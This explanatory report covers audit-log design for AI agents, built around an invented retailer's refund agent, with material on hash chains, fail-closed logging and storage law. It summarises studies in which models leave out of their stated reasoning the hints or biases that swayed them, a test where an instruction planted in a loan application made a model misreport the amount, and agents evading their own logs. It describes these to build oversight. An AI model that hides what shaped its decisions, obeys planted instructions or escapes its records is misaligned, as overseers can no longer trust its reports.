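*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for recording each step an agent takes, including its decisions. It is another individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. The first version, from March 2026, had no field for when the software wrote an entry relative to the action. Developers who had built on it pointed out that a log written entirely afterwards cannot show that a check blocked anything. The second version (01), dated 19 August 2026, requires that field and requires software to log a refused decision before any action could take place. It expires on 19 February 2027.

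| Question | Required | Optional or recommended | No dedicated field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted, on whose authority? | Agent's identifier; how thoroughly others have verified its identity | Component that wrote the entry | Person or team the agent acts for |
| What was it given? | Hashes of tool requests and responses | Hash of the input | The content itself |
| Which versions were live? | Agent software | AI model; policy reference; one hash of the configuration, in a session's first entry | Instruction version |
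| What did it decide? | Type of decision | Confidence; number of alternatives; hash of the reasoning | Reason in words |
| What happened? | Success, failure, timeout, blocked or escalated | Time taken; cost; hash of the output | Whether the decision was right |
| Did a person step in? | Reason and recipient, if the agent escalates | Override, with the reason and the original action | Approval without changes |
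| What does it connect to? | Session; previous entry; receiving agent, if the agent delegates | Earlier entry that gave permission | Later outcome label |

A hash is a short code computed from content, and it changes if the content changes. An auditor who has the courier's note can use its hash to check that this is the note the agent read, but can't learn anything about the note from the hash alone. Sharif chose hashes to keep personal data out of the log, and requires companies that retain the content to store it separately, linked by the entry's identifier. The refund agent needs that second store because nobody can judge a denial from hashes.

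Sharif's sample log of a £500 transfer has the same limitation. Its six entries show that the sanctions check came back clear, that the agent reported 0.97 confidence and that version 3.2 of a payment policy applied, but the recipient appears only inside a hash.

Readers could also misunderstand the word "outcome", which in Sharif's format describes whether a step went through. "Denied" means that a control blocked the agent, so the kettle denial would most naturally appear as a decision of type "reject" with the outcome "success". A retailer that searched its log for the outcome "denied" could miss all 4,000 customers the agent refused that week.

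With this format, the retailer might have noticed that something changed in week 9, because the configuration hash would differ from the week before. The hash would not show what had changed, since a new tool or setting would alter it too. The retailer could put the instruction version in the policy reference, but the format does not require one.

Sharif estimates that an entry with optional fields takes 800 to 2,000 bytes. At 2,000 bytes per entry, 14 entries for each of 20,000 claims would take about 560 megabytes a week, not counting messages or photographs, so storage is not a good reason to omit fields. The draft is not a reliable guide to the law. It gives 2 August 2026 as the date Article 12 of the AI Act takes effect, although the EU had postponed this in July, and it describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes when its subject is logging.

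OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are designed for people who keep software running. In late 2025, when the project still classed them as under development, they standardized names for the requested and responding models, settings such as temperature, the amount of text processed, the agent, the conversation and each tool call. Companies could also choose to record full instructions and messages. The conventions included an entry for the result of a later evaluation, which is closer to an outcome label than anything in Sharif's draft. They had no standard fields for the policy clause behind a decision, the limits of an agent's authority or a supervisor's approval.

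The retailer could reasonably use OpenTelemetry's names for the 11 steps of the kettle claim and write its own decision record that refers to them. Sharif's rule about logging refusals before the action would be worth adopting either way.

### Approvals, waivers and releases

The kettle record shows that version 15 was live, but not who approved its release or whether anyone had tested it. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording such human decisions in the same log as technical events, using three kinds of entry. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset, a model version or a wider release. A waiver permits a departure from the usual controls, for a limited time or scope. In an attestation, someone vouches for a claim, such as that an evaluation is complete. Each entry records the person responsible, their reasons, the systems it applies to, any conditions, and the supporting documents.

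For the refund agent, the entries around the fault might look like this:

| Date | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 27 February | Waiver | The head of refunds lets version 15 go live without the usual test on 500 old claims, provided that the team runs the test by 13 March |
| Monday 2 March, 08:50 | Approval | The operations manager authorises the release for all claims |
| Monday 2 March, 09:00 | Configuration change | An employee replaces version 14 with version 15 |
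| Tuesday 3 March, 14:02 | Decision | The agent denies the kettle claim under version 15 |
| Friday 13 March | Waiver expires | No test result on file |

An investigator who reads only the technical entries might blame the employee who made the change. The full sequence shows that a manager accepted the risk and that the team then missed the deadline for the test.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for a common log with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which model version and prompt templates were in use, how widely it had released the chatbot, and who had approved the release. In many organisations, they write, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. A common log would provide them, but the bank would still have to interview staff to understand why the customer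 received that advice.

Their basic entry has fields for the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, the model, the dataset and the deployment (one release of a model into use). It has no field for an individual decision about a customer or for that decision's outcome label. The retailer could link its decisions to these entries by writing the deployment's identifier into each decision record. An industry could add its own rules, such as requiring an approval before every completed deployment, and software could then flag any release that lacks one.

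The scheme also works when one company supplies an agent and another uses it. The supplier can publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, with a few non-sensitive details such as the model version. The company using the agent can link to that reference without seeing the supplier's raw data.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library, including a command-line tool that staff can use to record approvals, waivers and attestations. The library shows that the scheme is technically feasible, but they did not test it in a working organisation. They call for studies of how auditors use such logs and whether logging changes behaviour. They also caution that a log establishes the order of events but not their causes.

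### A model's stated reasoning as evidence

Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People disagree about whether to log it, because it is the most readable part of the record but may be the least reliable.

Stated reasoning can shorten an investigation. The reason in the kettle record points a reviewer to the photograph, and its omission of the crushed box suggests what to check next. If hundreds of wrong denials in week 9 gave reasons that ignored the courier's notes, the retailer would have a strong clue to the fault. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a structured format for recording reasoning, with fields for what a model claimed, the evidence it offered, what it tested, what failed, what was missing and the verdict. Its scores measure compliance with the format's rules, not the quality of the reasoning.

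The main objection to recording a model's reasoning is that it may leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added misleading hints to questions and checked whether models acknowledged the hints' influence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not, acknowledging some hints as little as 25% of the time, according to a summary in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026).

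Young used the same approach with 12 open-weight models. Each of 498 questions came with one of six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the final answer that a user would see for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
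| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A log of only the final answers would have omitted the hint in about two thirds of these cases. The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so a company cannot assume that findings about one model apply to another.

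These percentages are approximate. A word such as "source" or "pattern" can appear in the reasoning without referring to the hint, and a model may have chosen some of the wrong answers without using the hint. The percentages also depend on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two methods and found that models acknowledged the hints 69.7% of the time by one and 82.6% by the other.

Studies of decisions about people provide more direct evidence for a refund agent. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The researchers gave a model two versions of the same application that differed in one factor, and looked for factors that shifted decisions but weren't cited as a justification in the reasoning. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points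 more often. When the decision flipped, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern in one version and as acceptable in the other.

The effects were small, mostly 3 to 5 percentage points in the hiring test, and the loan and admission files were synthetic. In many other cases the models did cite the factor under test. But a reviewer reading the loan explanations one at a time would have found each plausible. A refund agent might similarly favour customers who write formally, one of the factors Arcuschin and colleagues found, without ever mentioning it.

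Agents face a further difficulty because they get much of their information through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with evidence of the user's preference. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. For every model, when an answer followed the preference, the reasoning was less likely to mention that influence if the preference came from a tool result. Across all cases, unacknowledged influence was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool results.

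Instructing the models to attribute every piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the difference on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the difference narrowed mostly because the models became worse at acknowledging preferences in the user's message.

Gema and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning helped another AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, detect when an answer followed the user's preference. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. The reasoning improved the score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more in both cases. The experiments used matters of opinion and tool calls that the researchers had written in advance, so the figures may not apply to refund claims.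 They still give little reason to expect that an agent's reasoning will reveal which tool result decided a case.

The retailer should keep the model's reasoning where it can, but label it as the model's statement and not as the cause of the decision. If the reasoning cites a factor that should not have counted, such as the customer's writing style, that is a good reason to investigate. A factor's absence from the reasoning is weak evidence that it played no part. The agent's software should separately list everything the model received, because the model's account may omit the item that mattered.

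To find out what influenced the kettle decision, the retailer can rerun the claim with one thing changed, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with loan applications. It could remove the courier's note or restore version 14 of the instruction, and repeat each run several times because the answers may vary. This requires the original inputs, the exact instruction and the settings. The software can record all of these without relying on the model's explanation of its decision.

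## Keeping the log complete and making changes to it visible

The retailer can rerun the kettle claim only if the original record still exists and nobody has changed it. A log is complete if no record is missing, and it has integrity if no record has changed since the software wrote it. If a server crashes and the kettle record disappears, the log is incomplete, even if every remaining record is unchanged. If an employee edits the kettle record to show version 14 of the instruction instead of version 15, the log loses its integrity.

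Missing or altered records can distort the accuracy figures. If an agent made 20,000 decisions in a week and 1,000 were wrong, its error rate would be 5%. If someone then deleted the records of 500 of those wrong decisions, the remaining 19,500 records would contain 500 errors, and the error rate would appear to be 2.6%.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

In a hash chain, the software computes each record's hash from the record itself and the hash of the record before it:

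```
h_i = SHA-256(h_{i-1} || e_i)
```

Here e_i is record number i, h_i is its hash, and the double bar joins two pieces of text end to end. SHA-256 is a standard hash function whose output is always 64 characters long. The first record has no record before it, so the chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. The software has to write every record in the same layout before hashing it, because even an extra space would change the hash.

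The table shows the kettle denial between two other decisions. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D-164511: approve £24, instruction version 15 | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | D-164512: deny £38 (kettle), instruction version 15 | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
| 3 | D-164513: approve £61, instruction version 15 | 9c07 | b2e8 |

Suppose an employee changes "version 15" to "version 14" in record 2. An auditor who recomputes the hash from 3fa1 and the new text gets 41d6, which doesn't match the stored 9c07. The employee could replace the stored hash with 41d6, but then record 3 would fail the check, because its hash depends on 9c07. To hide the edit, the employee would have to recompute the hash of every later record, which a computer can do for a week of refund decisions in less than a second. The edit would then be visible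 only to someone who had kept the old final hash, b2e8, where the employee could not change it.

Deleting the newest record is much easier. If someone deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still match their hashes, so the auditor sees a valid chain of two records with no sign of a third.

Counting the records helps detect accidental losses. Sharif recommends ending each session with a closing record that includes the number of entries. If the agent crashes, the closing record will be missing, so monitoring software can flag the session. The agent must insert a record of the gap when it resumes. An unsigned count doesn't stop someone who can rewrite the whole chain, because they can rewrite the count too. According to Shaw's review of the field, discussed below, revision 11 of Sharif's draft, from November 2026, adds signed statements of completeness.

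*Auditable Agents* ranks the protection of records on a four-level scale: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. The scale measures integrity alone, so a log at the highest level may still have records missing.

### Signed checkpoints, Merkle trees and outside witnesses

A signed checkpoint gives the number of records in the chain and the latest hash. After record 3, for example, it would give three records and the hash b2e8. The logging software issues checkpoints at intervals and signs each one with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. An employee who can edit the database but doesn't have the private key therefore can't sign a new checkpoint to match a shortened or rewritten chain.

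Records written since the last checkpoint are unprotected. The system Shaw (2026) tested in *No Decision Without a Record* had up to several hundred such records at a time. The refund agent makes about 119 decisions an hour, so hourly checkpoints would leave at most about that many records unprotected.

A Merkle tree lets someone check a single record without seeing the others. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. With four records, and H standing for SHA-256, the tree is:

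```
a = H(record 1)   b = H(record 2)   c = H(record 3)   d = H(record 4)
ab = H(a || b)                      cd = H(c || d)
root = H(ab || cd)
```

The retailer signs the root as part of its checkpoint. To prove to the kettle customer that record 2 is in the log, it sends them the record, the hashes a and cd, and the signed root. The customer computes b, then ab, then the root, and checks that it matches the signed root. For a week of 20,000 decisions, the retailer would have to send at most 15 hashes along with the record and the signed root. With only a hash chain, the customer would need every record from the kettle denial up to the checkpoint, including other people's claims.

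Checkpoints and trees do not protect against whoever holds the private key, because that person can rewrite the log and sign the new version. Detecting this requires an outside witness, a party beyond the operator's control that keeps copies of the checkpoints. The witness needs only the record count and the latest hash, so it learns nothing about customers. Brian Kuan, the developer of an open-source logging tool, says in a news article about the tool (*Halo-record*, Zorz, 2026) that software companies might accept such a log because customers' security teams have little reason to trust records that only the company can check.

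The right witness depends on who might dispute the record. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If two companies have agreed on an auditor, a shared public log or a timestamping service may be cheapest. They recommend a public blockchain when the parties haven't agreed on anyone to trust. Their system groups events into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and combines each root with the one before it, so a missing batch also leaves a visible break. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost $2.30. At that rate, publishing the roots for the refund agent's decisions would cost about 46 cents a week.

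People affected by decisions can also help expose missing records. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a system that gives the requesting program a signed receipt for each decision. If the retailer sent a receipt with every denial notice, the kettle customer could later demand the matching record, and the retailer could not plausibly deny having made the decision. A receipt exposes a missing record only if someone keeps the receipt and asks for the record. *CATP* (2026) describes a similar design and states that a receipt covers only the selected record and cannot independently prove the order in which the computer acted.

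### Recording before acting

A record that never reached the log has no hash, so none of these protections apply to it. Suppose the agent approves a £38 refund, the payment service sends the money, and the server crashes before it saves the record. The chain has no break, because the decision was never part of it. To prevent this, the software has to save the record before it pays.

The record also has to be on disk. Many databases can report that they have saved data a moment before they write it to disk, and a crash in that moment erases it. Beshane argues that every design must trade speed against durability, because a system that answers before the record is on disk cannot guarantee that the record will survive. In Beshane's tests, a prototype handled 27,193 requests a second without waiting for the disk and about 242 when it waited for every record. Waiting also raised the median response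 time from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds.

For systems that are high-risk under the EU AI Act, Sharif's draft requires a record before any action that moves money or changes another system. Under the draft, a second record with the result should follow.

The retailer must also decide what the agent should do when it cannot save a record. A fail-closed agent refuses to act. Alternatively, the agent can continue and leave a gap marker, a note saved elsewhere that an action went ahead without a normal record. Failing closed is better for refunds, since an hour's outage would delay only about 119 claims. For a system that alerts nurses to a patient's falling pulse, stopping could be worse than losing a record. The retailer could also combine the two by blocking payments but letting the agent look up orders and leave gap markers.

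Companies should decide explicitly whether an agent stops or continues when its log can't be written, and check how their software is set. Shaw found that the tested product continues by default and marks the gap, even for agents whose policy it is supposed to enforce. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested a system that saved an initial record before each action and the final evidence afterwards. When Xu made the writing of evidence fail, the system left 75 of 100 actions unresolved rather than mark them complete without evidence. Because this refusal comes after the action, it cannot undo a payment that has already gone out.

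### Shaw's test of a fail-closed log

Shaw tested whether recording each decision before replying keeps a log complete when the systems around it fail. The product tested, Oathpost, checks each tool call against a company's policy before the agent may carry it out. It saves its decision in a hash chain before returning it. If it cannot save the decision, it replies that the service is unavailable.

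Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault. Some stopped, crashed or froze the database, filled its storage, or cut or slowed the network connection to it. Others crashed Oathpost's decision service, or crashed or froze the rule-checking software and the temporary data store that it relies on. Shaw ran each fault five times and added five runs without a fault, making 70 runs of 75 seconds each. A separate program sent about 30 requests a second and kept its own list of the answers, which Shaw compared with the chain.

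| What the requesting program received | Requests | Found in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | 125,112 | 125,112 |
| "Service unavailable" | 29,166 | 1 |
| No answer | 1,668 | 287 |
| Total | 155,946 | 125,400 |

No returned decision was missing from the chain or appeared in it twice, and every record matched a request. Every chain also passed verification.

To check that the comparison could detect a loss, Shaw repeated the database crash with delayed disk writes. The database lost the records of 7 decisions that the requesting program had already received, at least one in each of five runs. Every chain still passed verification because the lost records were the newest ones. For the retailer, these could have been seven unrecorded refunds, and an auditor who checked only the hashes would have found nothing wrong.

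The result does not prove that losses are impossible. The danger is concentrated in the moments around each fault, and Shaw produced most faults only five times, so the 125,112 decisions are weaker evidence than a sample of that size would normally be. All the measurements come from one design, in a development version, on one Windows laptop. Shaw built both the product and the program that checked it. The tests did not include power cuts, dishonest operators or two faults at once.

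Similar tests of other systems give some support. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's action until the decision record is safely stored. Over 72 hours, Arslan killed and restarted the system's log-writing program 81,033 times and found no integrity violations. Shaw also cites Tracekit, another logging system, which lost nothing in 30 forced crashes in each of its modes.

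Switching to a backup server can cause records to go missing again. In another test, Arslan killed the main server while it was writing and switched to its copy. One in 40 of the records the main server had confirmed was missing from the copy, but the remaining log still passed verification. A retailer that relies on a backup server should wait until both machines have saved the record before paying.

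### Why "recorded" does not mean "executed"

In 287 cases, Oathpost recorded a decision but the requesting program never received an answer. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of those returned, arrived after the two-second timeout in the product's standard client software. If the agent fails closed, it does not act in either case, although the chain may contain a record allowing the action. The retailer would overstate its refunds if it counted every recorded approval as a payment.

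When an agent is allowed to continue without an answer (fail-open), the log can contain two records of the same call. Shaw made 17,810 calls through the standard client software while crashing the database, the decision service or the temporary data store. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded approval, and every fail-open call that ran left a decision record or a gap marker. But 65 calls left both, because the client stopped waiting and acted while Oathpost was still saving its decision. Adding up the two kinds of record would count these calls twice.

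The retailer has to ask the payment service whether a refund was paid. Xu tested this step by crashing an agent's software just after its action had taken effect. A version that did not check with the target system left the outcome unknown in all 100 cases, while the full version checked and resolved all of them. Retrying without checking can repeat the action. In 200 trials involving crashes or repeated requests, simpler versions repeated the action 117 times and the full version never did. The retailer can prevent double refunds by attaching the decision number to each payment and having the payment service reject any number it has already processed.

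### What complete records cost

At low load, saving the record took about 45% of the server time Shaw's system spent on each decision. Each company that uses Oathpost has its own chain, and the software adds records to it one at a time. Across five repetitions, one chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second (range 19.4 to 63.9) while answering 99% of requests within half a second.

The software locked the chain for about 13 milliseconds per record, and only about 2.5 of those were spent waiting for the disk. Delaying disk writes, the setting that lost decisions, raised the median on this machine only to 59.6 decisions a second, which is within the normal variation between runs. The distance to the database mattered far more. When Shaw added a delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction, the system returned only about one decision a second.

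The refund agent makes 0.03 decisions a second, so the median rate in Shaw's test is nearly 1,800 times what it needs. Even if all the claims arrived within a 40-hour week and the retailer saved 14 records for each, it would write only about two records a second. The delay for each claim would be small too. In one of Arslan's tests with loan applications, the median application spent 111 milliseconds in Janus and 1,351 milliseconds waiting for the AI model.

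The limit matters more for companies with many agents. One agent rarely reaches it. Kuan puts the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, at roughly 17,600 agent actions over five days, or one every 25 seconds. A thousand agents that each make a tool call every ten seconds would produce 100 calls a second, too many for a single chain in Shaw's test. Shaw also cites a gateway for language models whose operators measured more than 2,200 requests a second. That gateway keeps working when its logging fails, and an early version lost data without anyone noticing.

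Larger systems can write many records to disk at once or split the log into several chains. Arslan's system used the first method to save 195,393 records a second, with 256 programs writing at the same time. The virtual disk in that test may have reported some writes as complete before they were, so the speed for fully protected records could be lower. In Shaw's tests, four companies with separate chains completed about three times as many decisions as one company. A single company that split its log this way would need another record to link the chains, or someone could remove a whole chain unnoticed.

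### Keeping the log out of the agent's control

An agent that writes its own log can leave out its actions, even if it isn't deceptive. A customer's message might contain text that manipulates the agent into skipping the record, or the agent's software might crash before writing it. The people who run the agent may also have reasons to change the log. In the invented example, the operations manager who approved version 15 would benefit if the kettle record showed version 14.

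Sharif's draft allows agents to write their own logs only at the two lowest levels of identity verification. At higher levels, it recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through, sign the records with its own key. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) also proposes keeping the log's signing key away from the agent so that the agent cannot forge its own history. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that the company send its records to an independent custodian, which checks the hash chain and looks for missing sequence numbers. All three are individual proposals that have not been adopted as standards.

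Separate keys help only if the agent cannot read the other components' keys. In one of Arslan's tests, every component, including a program that checked loan amounts, signed its own answers, and all 186 signatures were valid. But the agent's software could read the checking program's key, so the signatures alone could not rule out that the agent had answered in the program's place. Arslan later changed the setup to give each component only its own key.

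The agent must also be unable to act without going through the recorder. Arslan's system can run as a proxy, which holds a tool call until it has saved the decision, or as a library inside the agent's program. The library records a refusal but cannot stop a program that ignores it. For refunds, the safest arrangement is to give the payment password to the gateway, not the agent.

Even with these precautions, the log cannot show that it is complete. K. Zhang wrote in an October 2026 Internet-Draft, quoted by Shaw, that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record. The retailer therefore needs to compare its log with lists that the agent cannot edit. The payment provider's statement should show one payment for each of the week's 16,000 approvals. If it shows 16,003, three payments were never logged or their records were lost. To check for missing denials,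 the retailer can compare the claims it received with the decisions it recorded and the claims still waiting.

### False entries

Cryptography can show that a record is unchanged, but not that it is true. In one of Arslan's loan tests, an application for €40,000 contained an instruction to report the amount as €4,000, and the AI model did. This was below the €5,000 lending limit, so the loan would have passed the checks. In a separate step, the same model recommended against the loan because the application gave no purpose, but it did not detect the wrong amount. When Arslan replaced that step with a program that approved everything, the system paid out €4,000 and the signed log preserved the wrong amount.

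Arslan also found that Janus could apply a person's approval of one payment to a different one. In a test, Janus treated an approval for 100 as approval of a request for 1,000,000. The system had passed its own audit because the audit checked each decision separately and did not compare the approved request with the one that went ahead.

An attacker who takes over the computer that writes the log can also add false records with valid hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system can protect records written before such an attack but cannot guarantee that later records are true.

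The kettle record is wrong even though no one tampered with it. The agent wrote that the customer dropped the kettle, and a hash chain would preserve that statement unchanged. The retailer discovers the mistake only because it also kept the courier's note about the crushed box and an employee later compared it with the record.

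## Privacy, storage periods and access

The evidence that exposed the kettle error also puts customers' privacy at risk for as long as the retailer keeps it. The photograph shows the inside of someone's kitchen, and other customers may explain a late return by describing an illness or a divorce. The agent decides about a million claims a year, so a thief who copied a year of the log would get about a million such files.

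A full log can also put the retailer at risk. If a tool call includes the password for the payment service, the log stores it. The log also stores the agent's instructions, and a fraudster who learned from them that the agent rarely asks for photographs below £30 would know to keep false claims under that amount.

### What each protection costs a reviewer

Redaction at entry means that software removes sensitive details before it writes the record. It should always remove passwords, because no reviewer needs them to judge a decision. Personal details are harder, because a reviewer may need them. Without delivery addresses, for example, a reviewer can't see that 30 claims in one week came from the same house, or that the agent misread a flat number. Replacing each address with a consistent code would reveal the repeated claims but still hide the misreading. Removed details can't be recovered,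 and the software also misses some details, such as an address label in the corner of a photograph.

Storing a reference in the decision log instead of the content itself leaves fewer copies to steal, but the reviewer then depends on another system's deletion schedule. For example, if a courier deletes its delivery notes after 60 days, a customer who appeals on day 80 can no longer use them to show that a box was crushed.

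The retailer already stores what the agent read separately from the main log, and it can encrypt that store. Staff who track error rates can then work without seeing anyone's messages. A reviewer who gets permission and the key can still see the full claim. The main danger is that the retailer accidentally loses the key and can no longer read the evidence.

Encryption also lets the retailer erase content. If each claim has its own key, deleting that key and all its backups makes every encrypted copy of the claim's content unreadable, including copies in backups. The content's hash stays in the hash chain. With a single key for the whole week, erasing one claim would erase all 20,000. At 32 bytes each, a year's separate keys take up about 33 megabytes.

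Key deletion works only if the chain never contained the personal data itself, because removing a name from a chained record would make the record fail its hash check.

The same problem is more severe for blockchains, which are hash chains that many parties hold copies of. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) recommend keeping the data off the chain and storing only a proof of its existence there. The guidelines only partly cover chains that one company controls, like the retailer's, but the board suggests that the same measures could help there. The board does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking data protection law. It also warns that encrypted personal data is still personal data, and that deleting the key does not protect the data if the key has already leaked or someone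 later breaks the encryption.

### Hashes of guessable data

Hashing conceals data only if the data is hard to guess. If the courier's note, "Outer box crushed", is one of 40 standard phrases, anyone with the list can hash all 40 and see which one matches. There are about a billion possible British mobile numbers, and a graphics card can hash them all in seconds. An employee who wanted to know whether a neighbour had claimed a refund could hash the neighbour's email address and search the log for the hash.

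The usual remedy is a salt, a long random number that the software joins to the content before hashing:

```
content hash = SHA-256(salt || content)
```

The retailer has to keep the salt secret and outside the chain, because nobody can test a guess at the original data without it. A keyed hash, which uses a secret key instead of a salt, gives similar protection. The EDPB considers hashes without a salt or key generally insufficient for personal data on a public blockchain. It regards even a salted hash as personal data, but once the salt has been deleted, the hash should no longer be linkable to the original data.

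### Erasing the kettle claim

The retailer could divide the kettle record among three places:

```
HASH CHAIN
  Decision number      D-164512
  Time                 Tuesday 3 March 2026, 14:02:11 UTC
  Versions             model A, software 3.2.0, instruction 15, policy 7
  Result               deny, policy clause 4.2
  Content hash         7be2 (salted)
  Later entry          24 March, outcome label: wrong
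ENCRYPTED STORE
  Customer, order number, message, photograph, tool results,
  stated reason, reviewer's finding, link to correction D-224731
KEY STORE
  Key and salt for claim C-77120
```

On 28 July, when the storage period for the content ends, the retailer deletes the key and the salt.

| Question | Before 28 July | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent deny a claim at this time under version 15? | Yes | Yes |
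| Has anyone changed the chained record? | An auditor can check | An auditor can still check |
| Was the denial wrong? | A reviewer can judge it again | The label says so, but nobody can check the label |
| Did the agent see the note about the crushed box? | Yes | Nobody can tell |
| Would version 14 have approved the claim? | The retailer can rerun it | Nobody can tell |
| Is the photograph a customer now produces the one the agent saw? | The hash can confirm it | Nobody can tell |

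The kettle denial still counts as one error in week 9, so the accuracy series does not change. But the retailer can no longer use this claim to investigate the cause of the error, or defend the claim's label if someone challenges it.

The remaining entry may still identify the customer. The £38 payment carries the decision number D-224731. If the chain linked that number to D-164512, anyone with the payment records could trace the denial from the customer's bank account, so the link belongs in the encrypted store. The retailer's email system also shows who received a notice at 14:02:15, four seconds after the decision. The retailer has to remove these connections as well as the photograph, or the customer could still be identified.

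It is uncertain whether the result is legally anonymous. The law firm Slaughter and May criticises the final guidelines for not explaining when encryption or hashing might amount to effective anonymisation. The EDPB also recommends keyed hashes as proofs of existence, which is hard to reconcile with its advice elsewhere against recording personal data on a blockchain in hashed form. The retailer controls its own chain, so it has the simpler option of starting a new chain each month and later deleting all of that month's records, keeping only a signed checkpoint with the number of records.

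People also have a right to have false data about them corrected, and the agent's statement that the customer dropped the kettle is false. According to the EDPB, it is sometimes enough to add a later entry that cancels the false one, even though the false one remains visible. In other cases the company has to erase the false data. Deleting the key would erase it here, but would also destroy the evidence of the agent's mistake.

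### Storage periods in law

Some laws set a minimum storage period, and others limit how long a company may keep the data. For high-risk systems, Article 19 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same rule for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, particularly data protection law, can override them. Like the logging duty in Article 12, they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

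Six months may be too short even for enforcing the Act. In their July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council gave the Commission's AI Office five years to penalise infringements in the systems it supervises, starting when the infringement happens or, if it continues, when it stops. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but a company that keeps its logs for only six months may already have deleted the ones that showed what happened.

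The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, instead limits how long companies can keep personal data. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the GDPR's principle of storage limitation requires a company to erase or anonymize the data once the company has achieved its purpose for using it and any legally required storage period has ended. The regulation sets no fixed time limit, so each company has to justify the storage period it chooses.

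California requires employers to keep data for much longer. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) sets the period at four years from the making of the record or the personnel action, whichever is later. If an AI system scores a job applicant on 1 October 2026 and the employer rejects the applicant on 15 November, the employer must keep the data until 15 November 2030. The rule covers the system's inputs and outputs, as well as data used to customise it for that employer. According to the law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2025), the regulations, in force since October 2025, doubled the previous period and also cover software that only helps a person decide.

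US securities brokers and dealers must keep records under Rule 17a-4. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (2012) requires them to keep some records for six years and others for three, with the first two years in an easily accessible place. The SEC, the US securities regulator, has since amended the rule so that firms must either keep electronic records in storage that nobody can overwrite or keep a time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion.

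| Rule | Who must comply | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Appropriate to the purpose, at least 6 months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Appropriate to the purpose, at least 6 months |
| GDPR, storage limitation | Anyone responsible for personal data | No longer than the purpose and other laws require |
| California, section 11013(c) | Employers with five or more employees, and some others | 4 years |
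| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokers and dealers | 3 or 6 years, depending on the record |

### Setting a period for refund claims

If the refund agent is not a high-risk system, no minimum in the table applies to it, and the retailer has to work out its own period. The content of a claim has to last long enough for outcomes to arrive and for customers to complain:

```
storage period = the longest of
  L + A    time for outcome labels to arrive, plus time to analyse them
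  C + R    time allowed for complaints, plus time to resolve them
  M        legal minimum, if any
```

Suppose nearly all labels arrive within 16 weeks and analysis takes another 4, while customers have 13 weeks to complain and the retailer needs up to 8 more to respond. Labelling and analysis then take 20 weeks and complaints take up to 21, so the retailer keeps the content for the longer period, 21 weeks. For the kettle claim, that period ends on 28 July. If the agent were high-risk, the six-month minimum would extend the period to about 26 weeks.

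A shorter storage period would distort the accuracy series. Suppose the retailer receives evidence of 600 of the week's 1,000 errors within 30 days and evidence of the other 400 later. If it deleted its records after 30 days, it couldn't match the later evidence to the decisions. If it then counted every decision without a known error as right, it would calculate an error rate of 3% instead of 5%.

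The retailer can't replace a record with an anonymous summary until the decision's outcome label has arrived. If an empty parcel comes back in week 10, the warehouse can match it to the decision only through the order number, which also identifies the customer. Once the label has arrived, the retailer can keep weekly totals for each instruction version indefinitely, since these show accuracy over time without describing anyone's claim.

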